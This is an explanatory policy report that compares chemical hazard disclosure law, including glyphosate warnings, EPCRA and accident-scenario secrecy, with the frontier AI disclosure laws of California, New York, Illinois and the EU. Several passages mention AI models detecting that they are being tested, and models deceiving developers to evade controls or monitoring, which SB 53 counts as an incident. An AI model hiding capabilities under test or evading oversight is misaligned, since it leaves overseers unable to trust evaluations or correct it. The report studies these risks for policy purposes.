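The main authorities agreed on the hazard of acrylamide and argued about the risk, but they disagree about whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, causes cancer at all. IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, after rating the evidence as sufficient in animals and limited in humans. The EPA reaffirmed in 2017 and 2019 its view that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA, according to a Supreme Court opinion quoted in Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

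The agencies may disagree partly because they ask different questions. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must decide whether the product is unreasonably harmful when people use it properly, whereas IARC doesn't limit itself to proper use.

California recognises both IARC and the EPA as authoritative, but under Proposition 65 a positive finding by either is enough to list a chemical, even if the other disagrees. California therefore listed glyphosate based on IARC's finding, and a state court upheld the listing in 2018. The next year the EPA called any label stating that glyphosate causes cancer a "false claim". In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the warning, including a version that gave the EPA's conclusion alongside IARC's.

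Meanwhile, people who had used Roundup and developed cancer were suing its manufacturer, Monsanto, for failing to warn them. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) reports that a dozen juries concluded that Roundup had caused the plaintiffs' cancer, and that Monsanto settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that state courts cannot hold a manufacturer liable for leaving out a cancer warning if it used the EPA-approved label. Federal pesticide law bars states from adding their own labelling requirements, so California probably can't require Proposition 65 warnings on registered pesticides either.

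The ruling decided who controls the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026) explains that people with new evidence can still petition the EPA to change or cancel a registration. But Justice Jackson pointed out in dissent that an approval that was right on the evidence at the time may later turn out to be wrong. One mistaken body can cause a false alarm when any of five can trigger a warning, but giving that power to a single body means its mistake may leave everybody without one.

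### Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

A regulator who lowers the threshold will miss fewer dangers and raise more false alarms. Better research can reduce both, but a regulator often has to act before the research exists. The rule for salting roads can be adapted to this decision. A warning is worth requiring when:

*p* × *A* > *C*

Here *p* is still the probability of harm. *A* is the loss a warning would prevent if the harm is coming, which is smaller than the total loss because some people ignore warnings and some harm happens anyway. *C* is the cost of warning, which includes printing labels, the value of useful things people give up out of fear, and the attention the warning draws away from other warnings.

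Suppose a solvent is 90% likely to cause rashes. If it does, the rashes will cost users $1 million, and a warning to wear gloves would prevent 30% of them, so *A* is $300,000. Now suppose an industrial process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. A warning would let people avoid a tenth of the damage, so *A* is $10 billion.

| | Rashes | Disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
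| Probability (*p*) | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Avoidable loss (*A*) | $300,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected benefit of warning (*p* × *A*) | $270,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of warning (*C*) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Lowest probability that justifies a warning (*C* ÷ *A*) | About 17% | 1 in 20,000 |

The rule recommends both warnings, even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

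The two recommendations are not equally reliable. If one expert puts the probability of rashes at 60% and another at 95%, the expected benefit is $180,000 or $285,000. Both figures are well above the $50,000 cost, so the regulator can ignore the disagreement.

Suppose one expert estimates the probability of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. The expected benefit of the warning is $10 million under the first estimate and $10,000 under the second, so the first expert would favour the $500,000 warning and the second would oppose it. Because the event is so rare, years without a disaster would do little to show who is right.

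Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this, because the rule doesn't specify which average to use, and the choice can change the result. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected benefit of $5 million, enough to justify the warning. But that average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so anyone who wants a warning only has to find an expert with a high enough number. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, treats them more evenly. It is about 1 in 32,000, which gives an expected benefit of $316,000, too little to justify the warning.

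A cheaper form of disclosure can avoid this disagreement. If the company could report the danger to a regulator or a public database for $5,000, both experts would support it, because even the sceptic's expected benefit is $10,000. This is a good reason to require reporting under EPCRA when harm is "reasonably anticipated", but to require stronger evidence before putting a warning on every bag of crisps. The regulator can then use the reports to decide whether a public warning is worth its cost.

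### Capability tests as evidence

AI developers use capability tests to look for dangerous abilities. They may ask a model to plan how to produce a pathogen or to break into a test network. A positive result, like a tumour in a laboratory rat, is evidence of a hazard, but it comes from artificial conditions, and someone still has to judge what would happen outside the laboratory.

The comparison is imperfect because AI developers lack standard tests, and because models, unlike rats, can often detect that someone is testing them.

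Negative results are therefore especially hard to interpret. OSHA's policy on negative cancer studies suggests counting a negative result only if the study had a fair chance of finding the danger. For AI, that could mean testing the final version of the model with its safeguards off, giving it the tools an attacker would have, and making a serious effort to draw out the dangerous ability.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is there, and never finds it when it isn't. If the test is negative, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

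(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

If the test detected the ability 95% of the time, the answer would be just over 1%. The developer couldn't rule out the danger in either case, but someone deciding whether to act would want to know which figure applied.

### "Cannot rule out"

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that define danger thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Because their tests are inconclusive, developers sometimes act before establishing that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a model still in development had reached the company's critical level for cyber capabilities. It classed the model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level on September 1. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about weapons when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

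The "cannot rule out" standard requires less evidence than any of the chemical laws. Under EPCRA, the EPA needs sufficient evidence that harm can at least reasonably be expected. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger has only failed to find sufficient evidence of safety. That standard seems sensible for the developer's own precautions. A few weeks of extra security would burden the developer, but a model that helps someone build a weapon could do enormous harm, and nobody could undo the release of its files.

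The same standard would work badly as a trigger for public warnings. It is hard to rule out every danger in a capable model, so most frontier models might soon carry the same notice, and the public would learn little from it. A developer could make the notice more useful by publishing what it tested, how likely the test was to detect a dangerous ability, and what result would change its conclusion.

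A chemical company has little reason to exaggerate how toxic its product is. An AI developer's motives are more mixed, because investors and customers may take a warning about a model's dangerous abilities as a sign that the model is powerful. This is one reason that a finding of danger is weak evidence when only the developer has made it, though it is more believable if it delays a profitable release.

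### "Foreseeable and material" risk

California's 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident causing mass death or injury, or very large damage. "Foreseeable" is close to EPCRA's "reasonably be anticipated". "Material" means the risk must also be large enough to matter, but the phrase sets no minimum probability. A 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster would surely qualify. A 1 in a million chance might not, although a developer could truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" either.

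A developer could therefore cross one of its own danger thresholds and still maintain that no foreseeable and material risk exists, perhaps because its safeguards make misuse unlikely. An official who disagreed would struggle to prove the developer wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to estimate such risks, and notes that both California's law and the European Union's rules recommend risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined.

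Other industries do have methods for estimating the probability of an accident. In a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, engineers divided a possible accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list completely. Errors also compound. Suppose a biological attack requires four steps and each probability could be wrong by a factor of three. The combined estimate could be wrong by as much as a factor of 3⁴, or 81, which is enough to reverse the decision about the disaster above.

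Singer and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may lock in ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society exposed. California addresses this by making developers produce and disclose more evidence. Its law covers developers based on the computing power they use and, for the fullest duties, their revenue, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before its developer must publish a safety framework. This approach is sensible because a law meant to produce evidence would defeat itself if it demanded that evidence first, as EPCRA did for the nine chemicals with too little data.

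### Who could keep a list of AI hazards?

Somebody would still have to decide which dangers need a specific warning. For cancer, IARC and the NTP make these judgements, and companies can't easily dismiss them as a rival's opinion or a plaintiff's theory. No organisation has the same standing on AI risk, though several could do part of the work.

Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, have technical staff and can examine models before release if developers cooperate. But governments also want their own AI industries to succeed. Independent testers such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, face less of that pressure but depend on developers for access. The International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries review research, is closest to IARC in method. Like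 any panel that relies on published studies, it is limited because much of the important evidence is unpublished and held by the companies.

A listing body would therefore need a right to see test results and run its own tests, which IARC has never needed for a chemical anyone can buy. It would also have to work much faster, because a process as long as the EPA's eight-year response to the Massachusetts petition would outlast several generations of models.

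EPCRA's arrangement is a better starting point for AI than California's or OSHA's. Outside scientists would publish their assessment of the hazard, and a public agency would decide, with written reasons, what disclosure it justified. California's experience with glyphosate and OSHA's experience since 2012 are the reasons for not requiring warnings automatically after one expert body's finding or leaving the final judgement to companies, respectively.

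The agency could list abilities instead of models, since a list of models would be out of date almost immediately. An entry might describe an ability, such as giving an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, and name a test for it and a threshold score. A developer whose model reached that score would have to report this to the agency, even if the developer thought misuse was unlikely. Each entry could expire after a year unless the agency renewed it, and anyone could ask the agency to remove an entry by showing that its test didn't measure a real danger.

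## What may a company keep secret when the public has a right to know?

American chemical laws let companies withhold information if publishing it might give a valuable formula to competitors or help someone attack a plant. The trade-secret rules follow a workable pattern, in which a company can hide a chemical's name but not its dangers. The security rules have been much harder to settle. Since 1999 the government has repeatedly changed how much the public may learn about possible chemical disasters, with little evidence on whether publication encourages attacks or prevents accidents.

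Disclosing information about frontier AI can expose trade secrets and help people cause harm, and the same document often carries both risks. For example, a full account of how a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities could be useful to a rival and to a criminal.

### Trade secrets

Under EPCRA, a company may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical, and it must send the EPA a claim justifying this. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* lists the filings where this is allowed, including the data sheets, the inventories and the annual release report. The notice a company must give immediately after an accident isn't on the list, so a plant can't use this exemption to keep the name of a leaking gas from emergency officials.

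To justify a claim, the company must show that it has kept the chemical's identity confidential, that no other law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably do substantial competitive harm, and that rivals couldn't identify the chemical by analysing the product. The company must still disclose the chemical's general class. Officials must make the health effects available, and anyone may petition the EPA to review the claim. A neighbour might learn that a plant released 20,000 pounds of a solvent and what illnesses it can cause, but not which solvent.

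OSHA's workplace rules let a manufacturer leave an ingredient's identity or exact concentration off the safety data sheet. The manufacturer must note on the sheet that it has withheld this information, and must still describe the chemical's properties and health effects. Under the 2024 revision, a manufacturer that withholds a concentration must give a range from a fixed list, such as 1% to 5%. In a medical emergency, it must tell the treating doctor or nurse the identity at once and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. In other cases, health professionals and workers can request the identity in writing if they explain why they need it and agree to keep it confidential.

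A company that claims a trade secret under EPCRA must send the EPA the claim and its justification. Under OSHA's rules, a manufacturer writes the claim on the safety data sheet and has to defend it only if someone challenges it. Companies rarely claim trade secrets in the TRI. Nobody has a full count of the claims on data sheets, because manufacturers don't file the sheets with OSHA. Having to justify a claim in advance probably discourages weak ones. But companies also have less reason to hide what's in a release report, because it reveals less about a product than a list of ingredients does.

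### Worst-case scenarios for chemical accidents

The security exemption grew out of the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Congress required facilities with large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to prepare risk management plans, which include an "off-site consequence analysis". The analysis estimates how far harm from a hypothetical accident could spread beyond the site and how many people live within that distance. More than 15,000 facilities had to file a plan, according to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000).

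Congress meant the plans to be public. The EPA hoped that residents who knew about a danger would press companies and officials to reduce it. It designed an electronic form so that it could post the plans online. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for American plants to attack. The EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but anyone could still request the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act.

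In August 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for a year, and permanently if the government issued rules on access within that time.

The act restricts officials and researchers who receive the data from the government, but not the companies. An official who deliberately publishes a facility's scenario without authorization can be fined but not imprisoned. The same penalty applies to publishing a state or national ranking of facilities based on the scenarios. A company may publish its own scenario, and once it does so without restriction, officials may repeat it.

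The act also required all but the lowest-risk facilities to hold a public meeting about their plans, summarise the scenarios there, and certify to the director of the FBI that they had done so. Small businesses could post a summary instead. Congress evidently thought it was safe to tell a plant's neighbours what might happen to them, and worried more about a searchable national collection of scenarios.

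Before writing the access rules, the government had to assess the risks and benefits of disclosure. The Department of Justice and EPA concluded that posting certain parts of the scenarios online would increase the risk of attack, but that disclosing them would probably significantly reduce accidents. As a compromise, they proposed providing the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms, where visitors could read those for up to ten facilities a month and take notes, but not copy or remove anything. The EPA later reported that the government had set up 55 rooms. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), its latest proposal to revise the programme, gives the limit as ten facilities a year.

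The agencies also proposed an online tool that would tell people whether an accident might reach their address, without naming the plant. Residents could use it to decide whether to ask further questions, and it would reveal very little to an attacker.

### Changes since 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the EPA took the rest of the plans offline, although the 1999 act restricted only the scenarios. Anyone who wanted a plant's accident history had to visit a reading room, ask a state or local official or file a freedom-of-information request. The EPA now concedes that this works poorly, because even large states have few reading rooms, and they are generally far from the communities at risk.

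The rules on this less sensitive information have changed with almost every administration since 2017:

| Year | Public access to information other than the scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Companies must answer requests from anyone within 45 days |
| 2019 | The EPA cancels that duty on security grounds |
| 2024 | Companies must answer people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and the EPA puts most of the data online |
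| 2026 (proposed) | The EPA's website replaces the companies' duty to answer, but loses its map |

Companies have mostly not had to carry out their duties to answer requests. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that the first Trump administration cancelled the main 2017 changes before they took effect, and that companies don't have to comply with the 2024 version until May 10, 2027.

Under the February 2026 proposal, the EPA's website would list each facility's chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency arrangements and scheduled emergency exercises. People could search only by county or facility name. The proposal would widen access in one respect, because anyone could use the site, including people who live more than six miles from a facility. But companies would no longer have to provide information in other languages, tell neighbours that the information is available,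 or disclose certain safety recommendations they had rejected. The EPA also asked for comments on taking the website down permanently.

People who want more than the website offers could ask their local emergency planning committee, but in many places that is a poor substitute. In a 2023 survey, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236, a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status.

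The EPA expects the whole proposal to save companies between $235 million and $242 million a year, according to OMB, the White House budget office. The EPA had estimated that the 2024 information duties would cost $12.8 million a year, so public access accounts for a small part of the savings.

Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports that the public comment period closed on May 11. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, still called them a proposal on September 24 in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

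### Does secrecy make anyone safer?

The best argument for restricting this data is that facts can become more dangerous when they are collected in one place. A fact about one plant may be harmless, but a national database lets an attacker compare thousands of plants in minutes. The Justice Department found in 2000 that criminals could benefit from a collection of facts that were already public, and the EPA relied on this finding when it cancelled the 2017 duty.

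Evidence of misuse is hard to find. The EPA cites researchers who documented 84 deliberate attacks on the chemical and petrochemical industries. Their database contains no terrorist attack on a processing plant in North America after the 1970s. The EPA still proposes to remove the map, although it knows of no new data that connects publication with crime and says the TRI has made facility and chemical information easy to find without increasing security risks.

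This is good evidence for publishing chemical names and accident histories, but weak evidence for publishing the scenarios, because the government has never put the full collection online. A long period without an attack is also only weak evidence that the danger is small, and the same is true of a long period without an AI catastrophe.

The evidence that publication prevents accidents isn't strong either. In 2000 the Department of Justice and EPA argued that it does mainly by analogy with the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). They found that plants the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their releases more than other plants did. Critics replied that the TRI records routine releases, not hypothetical accidents, and that releases had fallen mainly for other reasons. Heavy polluters may also have had the most room to improve, although the agencies saw the same pattern among plants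 that had fairly low emissions but received bad publicity.

A 2025 review supports a narrower claim, that people who learn about a possible emergency in advance know more about it and are more willing to act. That could save lives during an accident, but it wouldn't prevent one. Emerson, Rice and colleagues (2026) report in *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Companies had no duty to answer public requests in those years, so accidents can fall a long way without such a duty, though they might have fallen further with one.

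A rough calculation shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths at facilities in the programme since 2004, or about five a year. Suppose that publishing the scenarios online would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which would save 0.5 lives a year. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, publication would do more harm than good once it raised the annual probability of an attack by more than:

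0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 2,000

No historical record could show such a small change. Counting the 20,150 people Earthjustice lists as injured or seeking treatment would strengthen the case for publication, and assuming a deadlier attack would weaken it.

### What could an AI developer safely publish?

Much of what the public needs to know about a frontier model doesn't require the details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

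| Subject | Details to protect | What the developer could publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities | Test questions about weapons and the model's answers | The ability tested, the test conditions and whether the model crossed a danger threshold |
| Safeguards | Prompts that get past them | The share of attempts that succeeded |
| Security | Flaws the developer hasn't fixed | How many serious flaws testers found and how long repairs took |
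| Training | Code, exact data mixtures and unpublished methods | Types of data and a range for computing power |

Training details would mostly help competitors, though a hostile government might want them too. The other details would mostly help attackers. Anthropic has already published summaries that leave out details useful to attackers. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 gave the share of hijacking attempts that failed, but no instructions for the ones that succeeded.

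Some summaries could still be dangerous. An attacker could use a ranking of models by how much they help with weapons to choose which to try first, much as they might use a ranking of chemical plants. But disclosure seems to influence companies partly through comparison, so banning such rankings could make disclosure less effective. Developers could publish comparable figures on their safeguards and on how long they take to fix flaws, and give detailed scores for dangerous abilities only to regulators.

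The nearest AI equivalent of a chemical worst-case scenario is a risk model that traces each step from an AI system's abilities to a disaster. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that also looks for bottlenecks, meaning abilities whose absence would hold back an attack. Regulators need to know the steps and bottlenecks to judge which safeguards matter, but the same details could help an attacker plan. The developer could publish its overall estimate and main assumptions and keep the individual steps confidential.

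Some AI secrets will also lose their value quickly. A chemical plant's worst-case accident stays much the same as long as the plant stores the same chemicals, but an AI developer can fix a security flaw. Software researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish the details once a fix is available. An AI law could likewise make redactions about a security flaw expire once the flaw is fixed. This wouldn't work for information about biological weapons, because a software update can't make that information harmless.

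### Redactions under the California and New York laws

California's 2025 law lets a frontier developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

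The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, allowed redactions on similar grounds and also to protect the privacy of employees and customers. That version let the attorney general and state homeland security officials ask for the developer's safety document with only the redactions that federal law required. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

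The right to see the document on request was useful. Keeping the full text for five years makes a later investigation possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look at the redactions before something goes wrong.

California also gives AI developers more discretion than the chemical laws give companies. EPCRA's trade-secret exemption covers one kind of fact, while a frontier developer may redact information on any of several broad grounds. Under the 1999 act, the government decided which chemical information was too dangerous to publish, but a developer makes that decision about its own model. It could redact a test result in good faith because the details would help attackers, and also conceal that its safeguards are poor.

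### Who should see the rest?

Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argue that better AI risk modelling will depend partly on independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail. They treat as unresolved who should check a risk model and how much transparency that requires.

The 1999 chemical act is a fairly complete example of tiered disclosure. The public gets an executive summary of each plan, and visitors to a reading room can see scenarios for a limited number of plants. Qualified researchers, including those from industry and campaign groups, can get the full data if they don't pass it on. Officials can use the full data to prevent accidents and plan for emergencies.

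The public could learn that a frontier model had crossed a threshold for biological risk and what safeguards the developer had added. Vetted researchers could examine the test methods and results under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator could see everything.

The researchers' tier of access matters more for AI than for chemicals, because the developer may have done the only research on a new model's dangers. Researchers would need to be free to publish their conclusions, even if they couldn't publish the data. The developer also shouldn't choose which researchers qualify, since it could then exclude its critics. The reading rooms are a poor model for access, because few people will travel a long way to use them.

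Evidence that outside checks improve safety is limited even for chemicals. The 2024 rule requires an independent audit after a reportable accident. In 2026 the EPA proposed either abolishing these audits or limiting them to facilities with two accidents in five years, with the requirement expiring after ten years. It saw clear benefits from audits it had required in enforcement settlements, but had no figures showing that routine outside audits improve compliance. It was also unsure whether there were enough qualified auditors. AI could have the same shortage, since developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

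But those auditors have to judge whether a whole plant complies with its safety rules, which is a much bigger job than judging whether a redaction is justified. For redactions, the chemical laws suggest a rule that a company may withhold the recipe if it states the hazard and a third party checks the claim. Under that rule, a developer that redacted part of a report on biological testing would still have to disclose what ability it tested, whether the model crossed the threshold and why the rest was confidential. It would send the full text to the regulator when it published the redacted version, much as a company making an EPCRA claim has to justify it to the EPA at the outset.

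The regulator, or an independent expert it appointed, would then check whether the missing passage could help an attacker or competitor, and whether the public summary described it fairly. The second check is more important, because a misleading summary could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, while a needless redaction would leave them with less detail.

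## What must frontier AI developers now disclose, and to whom?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and issue a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also tell state officials about serious incidents and about risks from models they use inside the company, but the public has no right to see those filings. The three laws share most of their wording, but Illinois adds a yearly outside audit starting in 2028.

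As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two follow on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws still amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their frontier models in those states as well as everywhere else.

### Which developers California covers

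Senator Scott Wiener based the disclosure rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) on the advice of the governor's expert group, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later work on the same model. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 to refine the model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

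Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. An independent start-up with $300 million in revenue could therefore build a model as capable as any rival's without having to publish a safety framework.

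The legislature chose these definitions to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it accepted that their models might become dangerous later. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

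- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule could exclude some very large harms. An AI agent that cheated two million people out of $1,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but the definition would cover it only if all the thefts counted as one incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

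### What California developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles incidents and internal use. The law lists ten subjects in all but sets no minimum standard for most of them. For example, a developer could meet the requirement on outside testers by writing that it uses them only for its most capable models.

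Once a developer has published its framework, though, it must follow it. Since the start of 2026, a developer that ignores its own safety policy has risked a fine as well as bad publicity. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can change them, but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company relax a rule on June 1, release a model on June 8 and publish the new rule on June 30.

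Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts that reveal little about danger, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough, so companies that already publish one don't need a new document. Developers may redact any of these documents to protect secrets or security.

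A developer's duty to report begins when it makes a model available for others to use. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't have to publish anything about it, however capable the model is.

### What only officials see

Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and explain in writing.

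All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury (the weights are the numbers that store what the model learned in training);
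- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a gang copied a frontier model's weights, this definition would not require a report until somebody was hurt. Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs, and only if the developer decides that its own model has made a catastrophe materially more likely.

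Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review what developers send, but it only "may" review reports from anyone else.

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, and employees' reports from its public records law. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

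### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses.

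California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a serious problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this restriction to late amendments. The new protection also covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it wouldn't protect an employee who went to a newspaper.

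### Penalties, and who escapes them

California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, whereas private plaintiffs can sue under Proposition 65.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, publish basic transparency reports and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. New York and Illinois copied this clause, so the start-up with $300 million in revenue would have duties in all three states but face no fine under their laws for failing to report an incident.

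### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished its own bill, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act on December 19, and she signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the original act identified large developers by their computing power, while the amended act uses revenue, as SB 53 does.

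The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, keeps California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of incident. But it gives a developer only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. SB 53 doesn't define that word, so a company could investigate for some time before accepting that it has discovered anything. In practice, a developer covered by both laws would have to meet New York's deadline.

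New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording could make a vague framework easier to challenge. New York officials must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries that isn't quarterly.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and a contact for officials, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can also make rules, so the state could add reporting or publication requirements without passing another law. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53.

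Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act has no whistleblower section.

### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Advocates had also wanted outside audits in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither state's final law included them.

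Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks and public reports, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The audit section does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without having to say whether those were the right tests. News reports describe the audits more broadly, as safety audits of AI models. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, for instance, refers to independent inspections of AI systems.

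The audit could still reveal a lot within those limits. The auditor can see the published documents unredacted, along with other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must describe material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

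The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, which was allowed even for visitors to the federal reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios.

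State officials are entitled only to the redacted report. Illinois exempts any unredacted copy they hold from its freedom-of-information law, but doesn't require the company to give them one.

The audit and the duty to publish a framework both start on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the other differences from California's and New York's laws. Illinois requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare. It also requires a yearly registration statement. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the penalties match New York's.

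Illinois copied much of California's whistleblower section but left out the clauses on lawsuits, and its act creates no private right to sue. Retaliation is also not among the violations that can lead to a fine. An employee fired for reporting a danger would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

The secrecy clauses in both newer laws also appear to contain drafting mistakes. New York exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but developers file them under section 1422. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under Section 30, but its employee provisions are in Section 20. A court may well apply the clauses as intended, but anyone seeking the records could argue that the exemptions don't cover them.

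### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers far more models than the American laws do, and most of the information it requires goes to officials. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give usable information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. The American frontier laws do not require such a summary.

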